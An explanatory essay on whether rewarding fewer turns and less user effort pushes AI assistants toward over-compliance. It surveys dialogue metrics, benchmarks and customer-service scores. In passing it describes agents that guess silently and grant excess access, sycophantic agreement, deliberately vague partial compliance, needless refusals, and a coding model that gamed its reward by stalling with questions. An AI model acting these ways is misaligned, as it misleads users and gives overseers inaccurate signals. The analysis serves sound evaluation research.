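# Turns to task completion as a metric, and whether it pushes AI assistants toward over-compliance

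## Turns, user effort and over-compliance

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for people who write to it in ordinary language. Companies that build assistants need to know whether a new version serves people better than the old one, and one long-standing way to judge this is to count how much conversation a task takes. A turn is one message by one party, and a user's message and the assistant's reply together make an exchange. Turns to completion is the number of turns from the first request until the system records the task as done. Related measures cover user effort, the work an interaction requires of the user, which teams ask about in a survey or estimate from the conversation.

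Fewer turns and less user effort are often improvements. But an assistant also lengthens the conversation or leaves the task unfinished when it asks a question, raises an objection or declines a request. If developers tune a system to keep the number of turns low, it may learn to go ahead when it should have asked, objected or declined.

### Why product teams count turns

A company that stores its conversations can count the turns in all of them without a survey or a human reader. Task success, meaning whether the assistant met the user's goal by whatever test a study applies, is much harder to establish. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021) points out that a conversation typically ends when the user leaves, which does not show that the user got what they came for. Goals also change along the way, and an expert may consider a task finished with less information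 than a novice needs. Researchers in this field have long treated the number of turns and the elapsed time as part of a "dialogue cost" to keep low. Yet the 2021 review found no established basis for assuming that shorter dialogues give users a better experience, and it acknowledges that longer ones may.

Testing tools and guidance for developers now include turn counts. UpTrain's *Conversation Evals*, the manual of a chatbot testing tool, lists the number of turns as a key efficiency metric and recommends also checking that the chatbot resolved the query, in case the user got frustrated and left. Microsoft's *Evaluate multi-turn conversations*, guidance for companies that build their own agents, includes a sample test in which an agent must complete an order for office equipment in no more than six turns. Microsoft counts a user message and its reply as one turn, so the limit appears to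 mean six exchanges; the sample conversation has four. The same guidance makes goal completion the primary metric and includes another test that forbids the agent to assume what an ambiguous request means. This suggests that a team can, at least on paper, limit turns without letting the agent guess what the user wants.

There is also some evidence that the turn count reflects whether an assistant succeeds. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación et al., 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, along with each student's own account of the goal and outcome. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. Students reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with a follow-up message and 12.0% of those that ended after one exchange. The most common failure was misinterpretation, where ChatGPT answered a different question from the one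 the student had in mind and the student had to restate it. When an assistant stops misunderstanding people, they no longer need to restate their questions, so the count falls.

The pilot was small, and the students chose which conversations to report. Task difficulty probably also explains part of the gap, since coding conversations were long and prone to failure, while planning conversations were short and mostly went well. *Drift-Bench* (2026) tests the mechanism more directly by planting faults in the requests that agents received. On one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed an average of 4.38 exchanges to succeed in the baseline condition and 6.11 when the fault was in the user's stated intention.

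A low turn count can also mean that the user gave up. One student in the MonitrLLM pilot wrote of a coding session that it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped." A high count doesn't always mean the same thing either, because studies define turns differently. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) includes every call the assistant makes to an outside program, which the user may never see, so an agent can reach a high count without asking the user anything.

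### One request and four replies

Suppose a traveler holds two bookings and writes to an airline's assistant: "move my flight to Friday".

One assistant guesses which booking to change, changes it and confirms. The conversation takes two turns, and the system records the task as done. If the guess was right, no assistant could have served the traveler faster, but a wrong guess produces a wrong completion, which is a task recorded as done although the result is not what the user needed. The traveler may notice a week later and start a new conversation to fix it, but the original conversation keeps its excellent score unless somebody links the two.

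Another assistant asks which booking the traveler means. The traveler answers, the assistant makes the change, and the task takes four turns.

An assistant might object that, under the fare rules, the change costs more than a new ticket. If the traveler insists, the total is again four turns. If the traveler drops the idea, the system has no ticket change to record, even though the objection saved the traveler money.

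The last assistant declines because the booking belongs to someone else and the traveler has no authority over it. This conversation takes two turns, the same as the one where the assistant guessed, but the task stays undone. It would score well on the number of messages alone, but would be recorded as a failure in a count of completed tasks.

The right reply depends on facts that the request leaves out. If one of the two flights already leaves on Friday, the traveler must mean the other, and asking wastes their time. A question is a clarifying question only if it seeks information the assistant needs to do what the user wants. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations, similarly describes a good assistant as one that asks when a question is genuinely ambiguous and otherwise answers directly, without "performative clarification requests."

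Assistants also have options besides asking and guessing. *AgentHabit* (2026) sorts what agents do when information is missing, and its categories include asking and waiting, going ahead while asking, going ahead and flagging the assumption, and going ahead without flagging it. An assistant that moves the Lisbon flight and adds "I assumed you meant Lisbon" needs no extra turn if it is right and gives the traveler a chance to object if it is wrong. This works well for a draft email but less well for a ticket change that carries a fee.

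Pushback means telling the user that a claim, plan or request is mistaken, and holding to that unless given a good reason to change. If the traveler replies that an employer covers all change fees, the assistant should give way, because it has learned something. If the traveler only repeats the request more crossly, the objection still stands. The assistant may still carry out the change, because the money is the traveler's to spend, and doing so doesn't mean agreeing that the plan is sound. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure the difference between learning and caving in. They ask a model how probable an outcome is, then ask again with an unnamed third party backing that outcome, and again with the user backing it. An opinion is evidence, so some change in the estimate is reasonable. Any extra change when the opinion is the user's own counts as deference.

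Refusal means declining all or part of a request. It can be bare ("I can't change that booking") or come with a reason. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) adds a category called partial compliance, in which the assistant seems to cooperate but is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that it is withholding anything. A refusal can also be unnecessary, as when an assistant says it lacks information that it already has.

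### Over-compliance and sycophancy

An assistant over-complies when it carries out or agrees to a request when it should have asked a question, objected or declined. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) places models on a scale from fully compliant, following every instruction whatever the payoff, to fully non-compliant, maximizing the payoff whatever the instruction. In these terms, a model that refuses an instruction because it lowers the payoff protects the user from a worse outcome. Among the twelve models studied, some of similar size and capability landed far apart on the scale, and a single new release moved a model into a different category. The study concludes that compliance depends more on how developers design a model than on how capable it is, so the metrics developers use could affect it.

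Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers have measured it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of what a user did in a personal quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user frames a problem. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviors. If a user states that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that accepts the answer shows sycophantic agreement, and one that calls the user fantastic shows sycophantic praise, whether or not it accepts the answer. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic used a broader test for its Claude models that covered their willingness to push back, keep a position under challenge, give praise in proportion to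 merit, and speak frankly.

Sycophancy and over-compliance overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the traveler writes that the change is free, and the assistant knows it isn't but agrees and makes the change, the assistant is being both sycophantic and over-compliant. Silently guessing the wrong booking is only over-compliance, because the traveler expressed no opinion about which booking was meant and the assistant had nothing to agree with. An assistant that gushes over the choice of Friday but then properly asks which flight is sycophantic but not over-compliant.

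Models also guess silently in settings where flattery hardly arises. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of language models that plan actions for robots, describes a model that tries to find and fill "the coffee mug" in a scene where no single mug fits the description. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user barely knew. The instruction gave no access level, and the agent left the setting at "Full Access". *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied agents that manage live software systems and found that most actions on the wrong target came from requests that did not identify the target clearly. Agents could recover from vague wording about what to do as long as only one object could be meant. The traveler's message has the same weakness, since "move to Friday" is clear but the message doesn't specify which flight "my flight" refers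 to.

OpenAI's rules for its models also separate sycophancy from bad guesses. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" as one entry and stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" as another. A developer could fix one fault without fixing the other, so a study that finds less flattery does not show that a model makes fewer bad guesses.

### How a score changes a model

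A metric on a dashboard does nothing to a model until somebody acts on it, and there are two main routes.

One way the metric could push assistants toward over-compliance is through training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less so. The signals can cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. In preference training, a person picks the better of two answers, and developers commonly fit a second model to predict such choices and use its predictions as the reward. Ojewale and colleagues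 note that a rater's preference between two responses does not show whether either met the goal of the person who asked. A rater who doesn't know about the second booking may well prefer the short confirmation to the question.

The most direct way to include turns in training is a turn penalty, which subtracts an amount from the reward for each turn or question. Whether asking is still worthwhile depends on the size of the penalty and on how likely and how serious a wrong guess would be. Training on whole conversations also requires someone to answer the model's questions, often a simulated user, which is a program (usually another language model) that plays the person. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, consider the user the hardest part of the environment to imitate. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor, and they train its coding model,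 Composer, partly on the reactions of real users.

The other route is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behavior. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version. Cursor's test of an updated Composer found that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. An A/B test doesn't change a model, but teams use the results to choose which model everyone gets, so over many rounds the product drifts toward whatever the test measures. Teams usually add a guardrail metric, a second measure that must not get worse for the new version to be released. But if the main metric is turns and the guardrail is recorded completions, the assistant that silently changes the wrong booking passes on both.

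Turn count is a proxy for a goal that is harder to observe. In ordinary use it tracks that goal, because most long conversations are long for bad reasons. Optimizing for fewer turns can weaken this relationship, because training favors any behavior that lowers the count. An assistant can lower it by understanding the user better, but also by skipping a needed question, which is probably easier to learn. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control.

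Optimizing a proxy reward can make a model ask too many questions or too few, depending on what the reward leaves out. Composer's reward came partly from the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it never wrote could not lower its score. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates would have dropped sharply if they had not noticed the problem and changed the reward. A turn penalty would be expected to have the opposite effect on how often a model asks questions.

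### The question in testable form

Much of the best-known evidence on agreeable assistants concerns metrics other than turns to completion, such as thumbs-up ratings and return visits. Thumbs-up ratings measure user approval, which played a part in OpenAI's release of an overly sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025. The company began to withdraw it within days. Both metrics can conflict with a goal of fewer turns, because a chatty, flattering assistant may get better ratings and more return visits while its conversations grow longer. A finding about one of these metrics is a reason to suspect the others, but it doesn't show that they have the same effect.

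A direct test would train two copies of one assistant in the same way, except that one copy would be penalized more for each turn. Both would then receive the same mix of requests, some calling for a question, an objection or a refusal, and others only for prompt action. Independent judges would decide beforehand which is which. The comparison has to hold task success fixed, because a more capable assistant understands more and so asks less. It also has to count justified interruptions separately from needless ones, since the metric is meant to reduce the needless ones. The measure of success must give credit for correct refusals, or the experiment itself will favor over-compliance.

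The issue is then whether putting more weight on fewer turns, with task success held fixed, reduces justified questions, objections and refusals. The effect could differ for each, because a question usually adds one exchange, an objection may add several, and a refusal may add none but leave the task undone.

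## How turn counts and effort scores are computed, and what they miss

Engineers building spoken dialogue systems in the 1990s already had to weigh reliability against the length of the conversation. In 1995 Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two systems that gave out Italian train times. Both could misrecognize city names. One system checked each detail with a direct question ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). The other included its guess in the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and relied on the caller to object. The system that checked directly completed more transactions and needed fewer corrections, but its conversations ran about twice as long.

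Danieli and Gerbino could not tell which of these mattered more. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a method for settling such comparisons, and researchers still apply it to assistants built on language models.

### The PARADISE formula

PARADISE combines task success and the costs of the conversation into one score:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The symbol κ (kappa) stands for task success. Evaluators list the facts a conversation has to get across, such as the departure and arrival cities and the train time, and compare what the system and the caller ended up with against an answer key. If P(A) is the share of facts that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance, then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)). It equals 1 when everything matches and 0 when matches are no more common than chance. Correcting for chance lets evaluators compare tasks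 of different difficulty.

Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns, the elapsed time, or the number of utterances used to repair a misunderstanding. N puts these quantities on one scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. α is the weight given to success, and each wᵢ is the weight given to the corresponding cost.

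To set the weights, researchers have people converse with the systems and fill in a satisfaction survey, then use multiple linear regression to find the weights that best predict the ratings from success and costs. If ratings fall steeply as conversations get longer, length gets a large weight. Researchers drop any cost that doesn't help the prediction. Walker and colleagues point out that once researchers have the weights, they can stop collecting ratings and use the formula to predict them.

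The weights can determine which of two assistants scores higher. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that across all of an airline's conversations κ averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the number of turns averages six with a standard deviation of two. One assistant asks which booking the traveler means and reaches a κ of 0.90 in eight turns. Another guesses and reaches 0.70 in four. The asking assistant is one standard deviation above average on both κ and turns, and the guessing assistant is one below on both. If the regression gives α = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the asking assistant scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the guessing one −0.2. If it gives α = 0.3 and w = 0.5, the asking assistant scores −0.2 and the guessing one 0.2.

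The weights also determine how much a question must raise κ to avoid lowering the overall score. One more exchange adds two turns, which is one standard deviation here, so it lowers the score by w. To offset that, the question must raise κ by 0.06 with the first pair of weights and by about 0.17 with the second. A turn penalty in training has a similar effect, except that the developer chooses the size of the penalty directly.

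So it matters what users know when they fill in the survey. A traveler who hasn't yet noticed that the assistant moved the wrong flight may give a quick conversation the highest rating. Enough ratings like that would reduce the weight on success without changing the weight on turns.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen imaginary users of two systems like those of Danieli and Gerbino. The system that checked directly had the higher average κ (0.83 against 0.66) and the longer conversations (49.5 utterances against 27.8). The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances dropped out of the regression, largely because it was correlated with the number of repairs. The less accurate system, with its shorter conversations, scored higher overall (0.44 against −0.44), though the difference fell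 just short of statistical significance. The example isn't evidence about real callers, but it shows that the formula can rank a system first even though it gets more tasks wrong. Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that κ is no higher for a better solution, such as an express train that took a longer conversation to find.

### What the regressions found

Later studies used real ratings. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Walker, Passonneau and Boland applied the method to 662 conversations from June 2000, in which recruited callers planned trips with nine systems. Four variables explained 37% of the variation in satisfaction. Completing the assigned trip had by far the largest weight, at 0.45. Speech recognition accuracy had a weight of 0.17, total duration −0.15, and the average length of the system's turns 0.12.

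The researchers also logged the number of turns, but it is not among the four predictors. Callers may still have cared about it, since duration probably carries much of the same information. The positive weight on long system turns is harder to explain. The researchers suspected that these were the turns in which a system finally presented flights, but a further test didn't support this.

They then added counts of what the systems did in each turn, which raised the explained variation to 42%. Other things equal, callers were more satisfied with conversations that had more explicit confirmation ("You will depart on September 1st. Is that correct?"). However, the systems that confirmed explicitly mostly gathered all the details first and checked them together, so the result may not apply to a system that checks each item separately.

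In the same model, the weight on duration doubled to −0.31, while several steps that moved the booking forward had positive weights. Callers seem to have minded time spent without progress more than the length of the call itself. A plain turn count doesn't distinguish turns that advance the booking from turns that don't.

Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues (2011), in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, tried the method on phone calls between librarians and patrons of a braille and talking-book library in New York. They fitted a model to 50 calls and tested it on another 26. The share of requested books the librarian identified predicted satisfaction in the first group but not in the second, and measures of length and effort were even less reliable. In the least successful call, the librarian identified only 62.5% of the books, yet its satisfaction rating, 4.7 out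 of 5, was the highest in the collection.

This is weak evidence against success as a predictor. Two annotators, not the patrons, supplied the ratings after listening to the recordings. More than 90% of requests succeeded, so success varied little, and the researchers tried 50 possible predictors on a small number of calls. Their explanation is still useful for thinking about turns. Some patrons started by asking for any book by a certain author, and the extra turns they spent choosing a title with the librarian were part of the service.

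The most worrying result comes from *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), in which 49 hired programmers worked with GitHub Copilot, a current coding assistant. They judged whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. On a four-point scale where 3 means "agree", they rated Copilot's answers between 3.27 and 3.34 on average. But measured against the judgment of two experts, Copilot's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.38 on whether the program met a requirement and 0.20 on where in the code to look. One participant strongly agreed with Copilot's answer about a requirement for creating passwords, even though it pointed to a file for resetting them.

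The researchers then ran a PARADISE regression on 32 of the conversations. Satisfaction fell with the average length of Copilot's responses and with the number of turns that supplied information, and rose when Copilot took the initiative. They had excluded the total number of turns beforehand because it was almost perfectly correlated (0.98) with the number of information-supplying turns, so longer conversations also went with lower satisfaction. Task success was the last candidate they removed, because it did not significantly predict satisfaction, but with only 32 conversations the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues nevertheless warn, "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect that doing so would make wrong answers more convincing and leave accuracy unchanged.

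Success mattered a lot to the travelers but little to the programmers, perhaps because the travelers had an assigned trip and could hear whether the system had got it right, while the programmers were asking Copilot about something they could not easily check. If so, satisfaction is least informative on the tasks where people most need help.

### Newer measures of turns

Recent benchmarks count turns directly instead of fitting weights to satisfaction ratings. They either leave failed tasks out of the average or score them as zero.

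Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, removed or blurred information in programming tasks and observed whether coding agents asked for it. A missing premise might be that the program should sort a list in descending order. Let P be the set of missing premises, R the set that the agent recovered by asking, and Turn(p) the turn in which it recovered premise p. The count starts at 1, and one turn here appears to cover the agent's question and the answer. Average Turns to Clarify is then

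ATC = (1/|R|) · Σ Turn(p), summed over the premises in R

where |R| is the number of premises in R. Lower is better. Premises that the agent never asked about do not enter the sum, and if it recovered none at all, the measure is undefined and the task drops out of the average.

Efficiency-Adjusted Recall closes this gap by dividing by all the missing premises:

EAR = (1/|P|) · Σ 1/log₂(Turn(p) + 1), summed over the premises in R

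An agent earns a full point for a premise it recovers in turn 1, 0.63 for one it recovers in turn 2, 0.5 for one it recovers in turn 3, and nothing for one it never recovers. Suppose a task lacks four premises. An agent that asks about one in turn 1 and then starts coding has a perfect ATC of 1.0 but an EAR of only 0.25. An agent that recovers two premises in turn 1 and two in turn 2 has a worse ATC of 1.5 but a better EAR of 0.82.

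The same thing happens in the results for real agents. Here are four of the eleven:

| Agent | Share of missing premises recovered | ATC (lower is better) | EAR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 0.951 | 1.493 | 0.722 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.930 | 1.900 | 0.605 |
| O4 | 0.712 | 1.576 | 0.522 |
| Aider-GPT5 | 0.396 | 1.576 | 0.290 |

On ATC alone, Aider-GPT5 ties with O4 and beats Claude Opus 4.1, although it failed to recover about 60% of the missing information. GPT5-Coder is best on all three measures, so an assistant can be thorough and still take few turns.

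The EAR scores that Li and colleagues list are approximations. They match the result of putting each agent's average recall and average turn into the formula, instead of scoring every premise. This understates the score of an agent that spreads its questions over several turns. For example, if an agent recovers half the premises in turn 1 and the other half in turn 3, its exact EAR is 0.75, but the approximation gives 0.63.

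Both measures also favor agents that put all their questions into one message. GPT5-Coder tends to do this, while Qwen2.5-Coder asks one question at a time and identifies what else it needs only after each reply. Li and colleagues note that a batch of questions takes fewer turns but gives the user more to read at once. A message with ten questions still counts as one turn. Fewer turns may not mean more satisfied users here, since Copilot's users disliked long responses most.

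Never asking for the missing information would have led to failure on most of these tasks. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of them with that information and for 9% without it.

*Drift-Bench* uses a simpler formula. Its Average Interaction Rounds is the average number of exchanges per successful task, so it leaves out failures. In tasks where agents call outside services, scores fell by an average of 20% relative to the baseline when the request lacked a detail the agent needed or contained a wrong one, and letting agents ask questions made the results worse still. Yet successful tasks took an average of 3.14 exchanges, compared with 3.35 in the baseline. By this measure the agents became more efficient while completing fewer tasks, probably because the harder tasks had dropped out of the average.

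Including failed tasks in the average would not solve the problem. With ambiguously worded requests to outside services, Llama-4's failed tasks averaged 0.59 exchanges and its successful ones 1.33. GPT-5.2's failed tasks averaged 6.84 exchanges and its successful ones 4.16. Llama-4 would therefore score better for failing quickly, and GPT-5.2 would score worse for having kept trying.

Some evaluators ask a language model to grade efficiency instead of counting. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) used one to grade nine models on how economically they used turns and outside programs, and to judge separately whether each request had succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini got the best efficiency grade but had the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%, so an evaluator who saw only the efficiency grades would have picked one of the least successful models. GLM-5.2 had the second-highest success rate and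 the second-lowest efficiency grade. The two measures don't always conflict, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate and the second-best efficiency grade.

### The Customer Effort Score

Customer service departments have their own way of measuring effort, largely unrelated to dialogue research. *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Dixon, Freeman and Toman, 2010) introduced the Customer Effort Score, a single survey question: "How much effort did you personally have to put forth to handle your request?" Customers answer from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the company averages the answers.

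The article drew on a survey of more than 75,000 people who had recently contacted a company by phone, chat, e-mail or website. Among those who reported low effort, 94% said they intended to buy again and 1% said they would speak badly of the company. Among those who had a hard time, 81% said they would speak badly of it. Dixon and his co-authors concluded that effort predicted loyalty better than either satisfaction or the Net Promoter Score, which is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the company.

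In this survey, however, loyalty meant what customers said they intended to do. Call Centre Helper's *Debunking the Customer Effort Score* objects to this and to the article's omission of the underlying data and statistical details. A stronger test has to follow the same customers over time, as *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention* (De Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel, 2015) did with customers of 93 firms in 18 industries. According to MeasuringU, a research firm, 6,649 Dutch respondents rated the firms, and 1,308 responses to a second survey two years later recorded which firms people still dealt with. About 27% of the customer relationships had ended. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by The Financial Brand, the effort score had "little to no predictive power" for retention on its own and did worst of all the measures tested. The share of customers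 giving one of the top two satisfaction ratings did best overall, although the best measure varied by industry.

This weakens the main commercial argument for using the score, because an assistant that lowers reported effort may not keep customers. It leaves open whether the score reflects how well a conversation went, since retention does not measure task success.

The effort score can also move without much change in what the customer gets. Osram Sylvania, a lighting company, searched its call transcripts for words that upset customers, such as "can't" and "won't", and coached its staff to avoid them. Instead of saying that an item was out of stock, staff told callers when it would be available. The company's effort score fell from 2.8 to 2.2. The date is useful to the caller, but the item arrives no sooner. This is partly good news for AI assistants, because it suggests that a well-phrased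 refusal need not feel like much work to the user. But a developer can't tell from a falling effort score whether the assistant solves more problems or has only become more agreeable.

Dixon and colleagues distinguished low effort from speed, and called incentives that reward speed over quality perhaps the greatest single barrier to reducing customer effort. An Australian telecommunications company removed all productivity measures from its representatives' scorecards and instead judged them by short interviews with customers. Calls became slightly longer, and repeat calls fell by 58%. This was one company with no comparison group, but the result is what one would expect if short calls had been leaving problems unsolved.

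### Resolution and containment

Companies that use automated assistants for customer service commonly track two rates. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a human employee taking over. The resolution rate is the share in which the company counts the customer's problem as solved.

Containment doesn't measure whether customers got help, so a customer who closes the window in disgust still counts as contained. A resolution rate depends heavily on the rule for deciding what counts as solved. The company can ask the customer, have somebody read the conversation, or check whether the refund or booking went through. A cheaper rule is to assume success when the customer stops writing and doesn't ask for a human agent.

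Under a silence rule, the assistant that moved the wrong flight gets full credit as long as the traveler doesn't notice the mistake during the conversation. So does a needless refusal, if the traveler gives up and leaves. The rule rewards whatever makes people stop writing, which isn't always compliance. A clarifying question does badly because it invites another message and gives the traveler a chance to ask for a human. If the traveler never answers the question, the company has to decide whether to count that silence as a success too.

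Call centers had this problem long before chatbots did. Many report first-contact resolution, the share of problems they solve in a single call. Dixon and colleagues found that half the time this figure doesn't show anything about repeat calls or the reasons for them. They recommend counting how many customers call again within 7 to 14 days, and warn that this will make a company's performance look worse.

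A repeat call doesn't always mean the first one failed. In their survey, 22% of repeat calls concerned a follow-on issue, which could arise even when the representative had dealt properly with the original problem. Another 24% had emotional causes, such as distrust of the information or dislike of the answer. A customer who got a correct "no" may well call again to try for a "yes". Counting repeat contacts therefore catches wrong completions that a silence rule misses, but it will also count some justified refusals and objections against the assistant.

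### Mistakes that fall outside the conversation

Most of these problems come from what the evaluator leaves out of the count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, 100 travelers write to an airline. Sixty of their requests are clear and take two turns each, and forty are ambiguous. One assistant asks a question about each ambiguous request, takes four turns, and gets them all right. Another guesses, takes two turns on every request, and gets half of the ambiguous ones wrong.

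| How the airline counts | Assistant that asks | Assistant that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns, successful tasks only | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| All turns divided by number of successes | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| All turns, including a six-turn repair for each mistake, per traveler | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The guessing assistant averages fewer turns on successful tasks, even though the airline knows exactly which tasks succeeded, because that average leaves out the failures. Dividing the turns from all tasks by the number of successes narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The order can change only if the airline links each mistake to the later conversation that repairs it and counts those turns too. With these numbers, guessing saves turns overall only if a repair takes fewer than four. Even that comparison treats a wrong flight as just a few extra messages, and leaves out the greater harm to a traveler who discovers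 the mistake at the airport.

Linking conversations is difficult because travelers may phone instead of writing, use another account, or fix the booking on the website. Some never come back. An airline that counts only the repairs it can trace will still underestimate the problems that guessing causes.

The Communicator data include wrong completions, in which callers finished the call with a different trip from the one the researchers had assigned. Walker, Passonneau and Boland considered counting these as successes, since a system can only act on what it has recognized and some callers may not have been paying attention. They decided against it after reading the transcripts, because in some calls accepting another trip looked like a rational reaction to a system that kept misrecognizing the caller's speech. An automatic record would have shown a completed booking, and the researchers could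 see that the caller had settled for another trip only by comparing it with the assigned one.

The unit of counting matters even without any repairs. Each conversation in *ToolTurns* consists of three related requests. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 69.6% of the individual requests but got all three right in only 39.8% of conversations. A company that logs every request as a separate session would report a 69.6% success rate, even though most customers who needed all three answers would not have gotten them.

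Averages can also hide missing results. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests assistants on coding tasks with simulated users who have different preferences, and scores how well each assistant meets those preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.49 on 24 of the 600 planned conversations, while Gemini 3.8 scored 87.49 on all 600. Nothing suggests that the missing conversations were failures, but the 24 may have been unusually easy, so the scores don't show which assistant is better.

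### Users played by programs

ClarEval, Drift-Bench and ToolTurns use simulated users because thousands of test conversations with real people would be slow and expensive. Their turn counts therefore depend on how the simulated users behave.

ClarEval's simulated user follows a fixed script. If the agent asks how to order a list, the user replies, "Sort it descending." This user always has the answer ready and never gets annoyed or leaves. Drift-Bench simulates the user with a language model, which receives the user's true intention and a personality to imitate. Real people are often less prepared. A traveler may have to search old emails for a booking number, or may not have decided which flight to give up.

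The simulated user's personality alone makes a large difference to scores. In *Drift-Bench*, agents succeeded 56.6% of the time on average with "avoidant" users, who are reluctant to give details, and more than 67% of the time with "rational" and "spontaneous" ones. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged over all personalities. Llama-4's success rate ranged from 41.8% with avoidant users to 68.3% with spontaneous ones. In *PersonaChatBench*, average scores for meeting users' preferences ranged from 84.08 for a learner who wants examples first to 96.49 for a professional who wants detailed explanations and carefully typed code. If a developer tests with only one kind of simulated user, the results may depend on that choice as much as on the assistant.

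Simulated users also make mistakes. Gholami and colleagues had a language model check 1,272 messages from their simulated user, and it flagged 42.7% of them for faults such as ignoring what the assistant had just said, repeating earlier messages, and failing to move the task forward. The same model then rewrote most of the flagged messages. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, human annotators preferred the rewritten version 63.3% of the time, a modest improvement. A program wrote both versions, so the test does not measure how closely either resembles what a real customer would write.

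A direct test would put the same questions to people and to programs imitating those people. *PrivacySIM* (2026) does this for privacy decisions. It gives a language model a survey participant's background and attitudes, then asks it to answer as that person would on a questionnaire about sharing health information. Questionnaire answers leave out much of what matters for turn counts, such as whether someone would answer a third question or leave after the second.

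A simulated user that answers every question instantly and correctly makes asking look less burdensome than it is, so an assistant tuned against it may ask too many questions. If the simulated user ignores questions or repeats itself, asking looks useless, and the assistant may learn to guess instead.

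## When a cost per turn makes asking a losing choice

An assistant that asks a question takes some of the user's time to reduce the risk of a mistake. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a simple rule for when this is worth doing. We can use the same rule to work out what happens when a developer penalizes questions too heavily or fails to count some mistakes.

### The ask-or-guess inequality

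Let p be the chance that the assistant succeeds by guessing and q the chance that it succeeds after asking. Success earns a reward R, failure incurs a loss L, and the question costs c. On average, guessing is worth pR − (1 − p)L and asking is worth qR − (1 − q)L − c. Subtract the first from the second, and asking pays when

(q − p)(R + L) > c

The left side is the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the gap between succeeding and failing.

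Suppose the traveler with two bookings writes "move my flight to Friday", and 70% of travelers in this position mean the earlier flight, so p = 0.7. Suppose also that the assistant picks the right flight 95% of the time after asking, because a few people answer unclearly. If R and L are both 10 points, guessing is worth 4 points and asking is worth 9 − c, so the assistant should ask when c is below 5 points and guess when it is above.

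The switching point moves with the stakes, even if the probabilities and the reward stay the same:

| Task | Loss from a wrong guess (L) | Cost at which guessing becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email about the flight | 0 | 2.5 |
| Move the flight, changes free | 10 | 5 |
| Move the flight, nonrefundable fee | 50 | 15 |

If the time and annoyance of a question amount to a 1-point loss for the traveler, the assistant should ask in all three cases. If the developer sets the penalty at 6 points per question, guessing becomes the better choice in the first two. With a penalty that matches the real burden, asking remains the better choice in all three, so penalizing questions isn't a mistake in itself.

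*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, with any number of possible intentions and actions. Its agent estimates how good its best action would be after hearing the answer, subtracts how good its best action is now, and asks only if the difference exceeds the cost of the question. The agent was tested on a guessing game in which identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a patient's conversation with a doctor was worth 10. At the same cost per question, it asked more questions about the patient than an agent that stopped at a fixed level of confidence.

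They also varied the penalty per question in this game, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 0.01 per question, their agent scored 8.64 and beat every alternative. At 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, which scored 0, while always asking five questions scored −4.60. An agent that asks nothing in this game is almost never right. It won only because the penalty was so high and the scoring appears to give a wrong diagnosis zero points instead of a loss.

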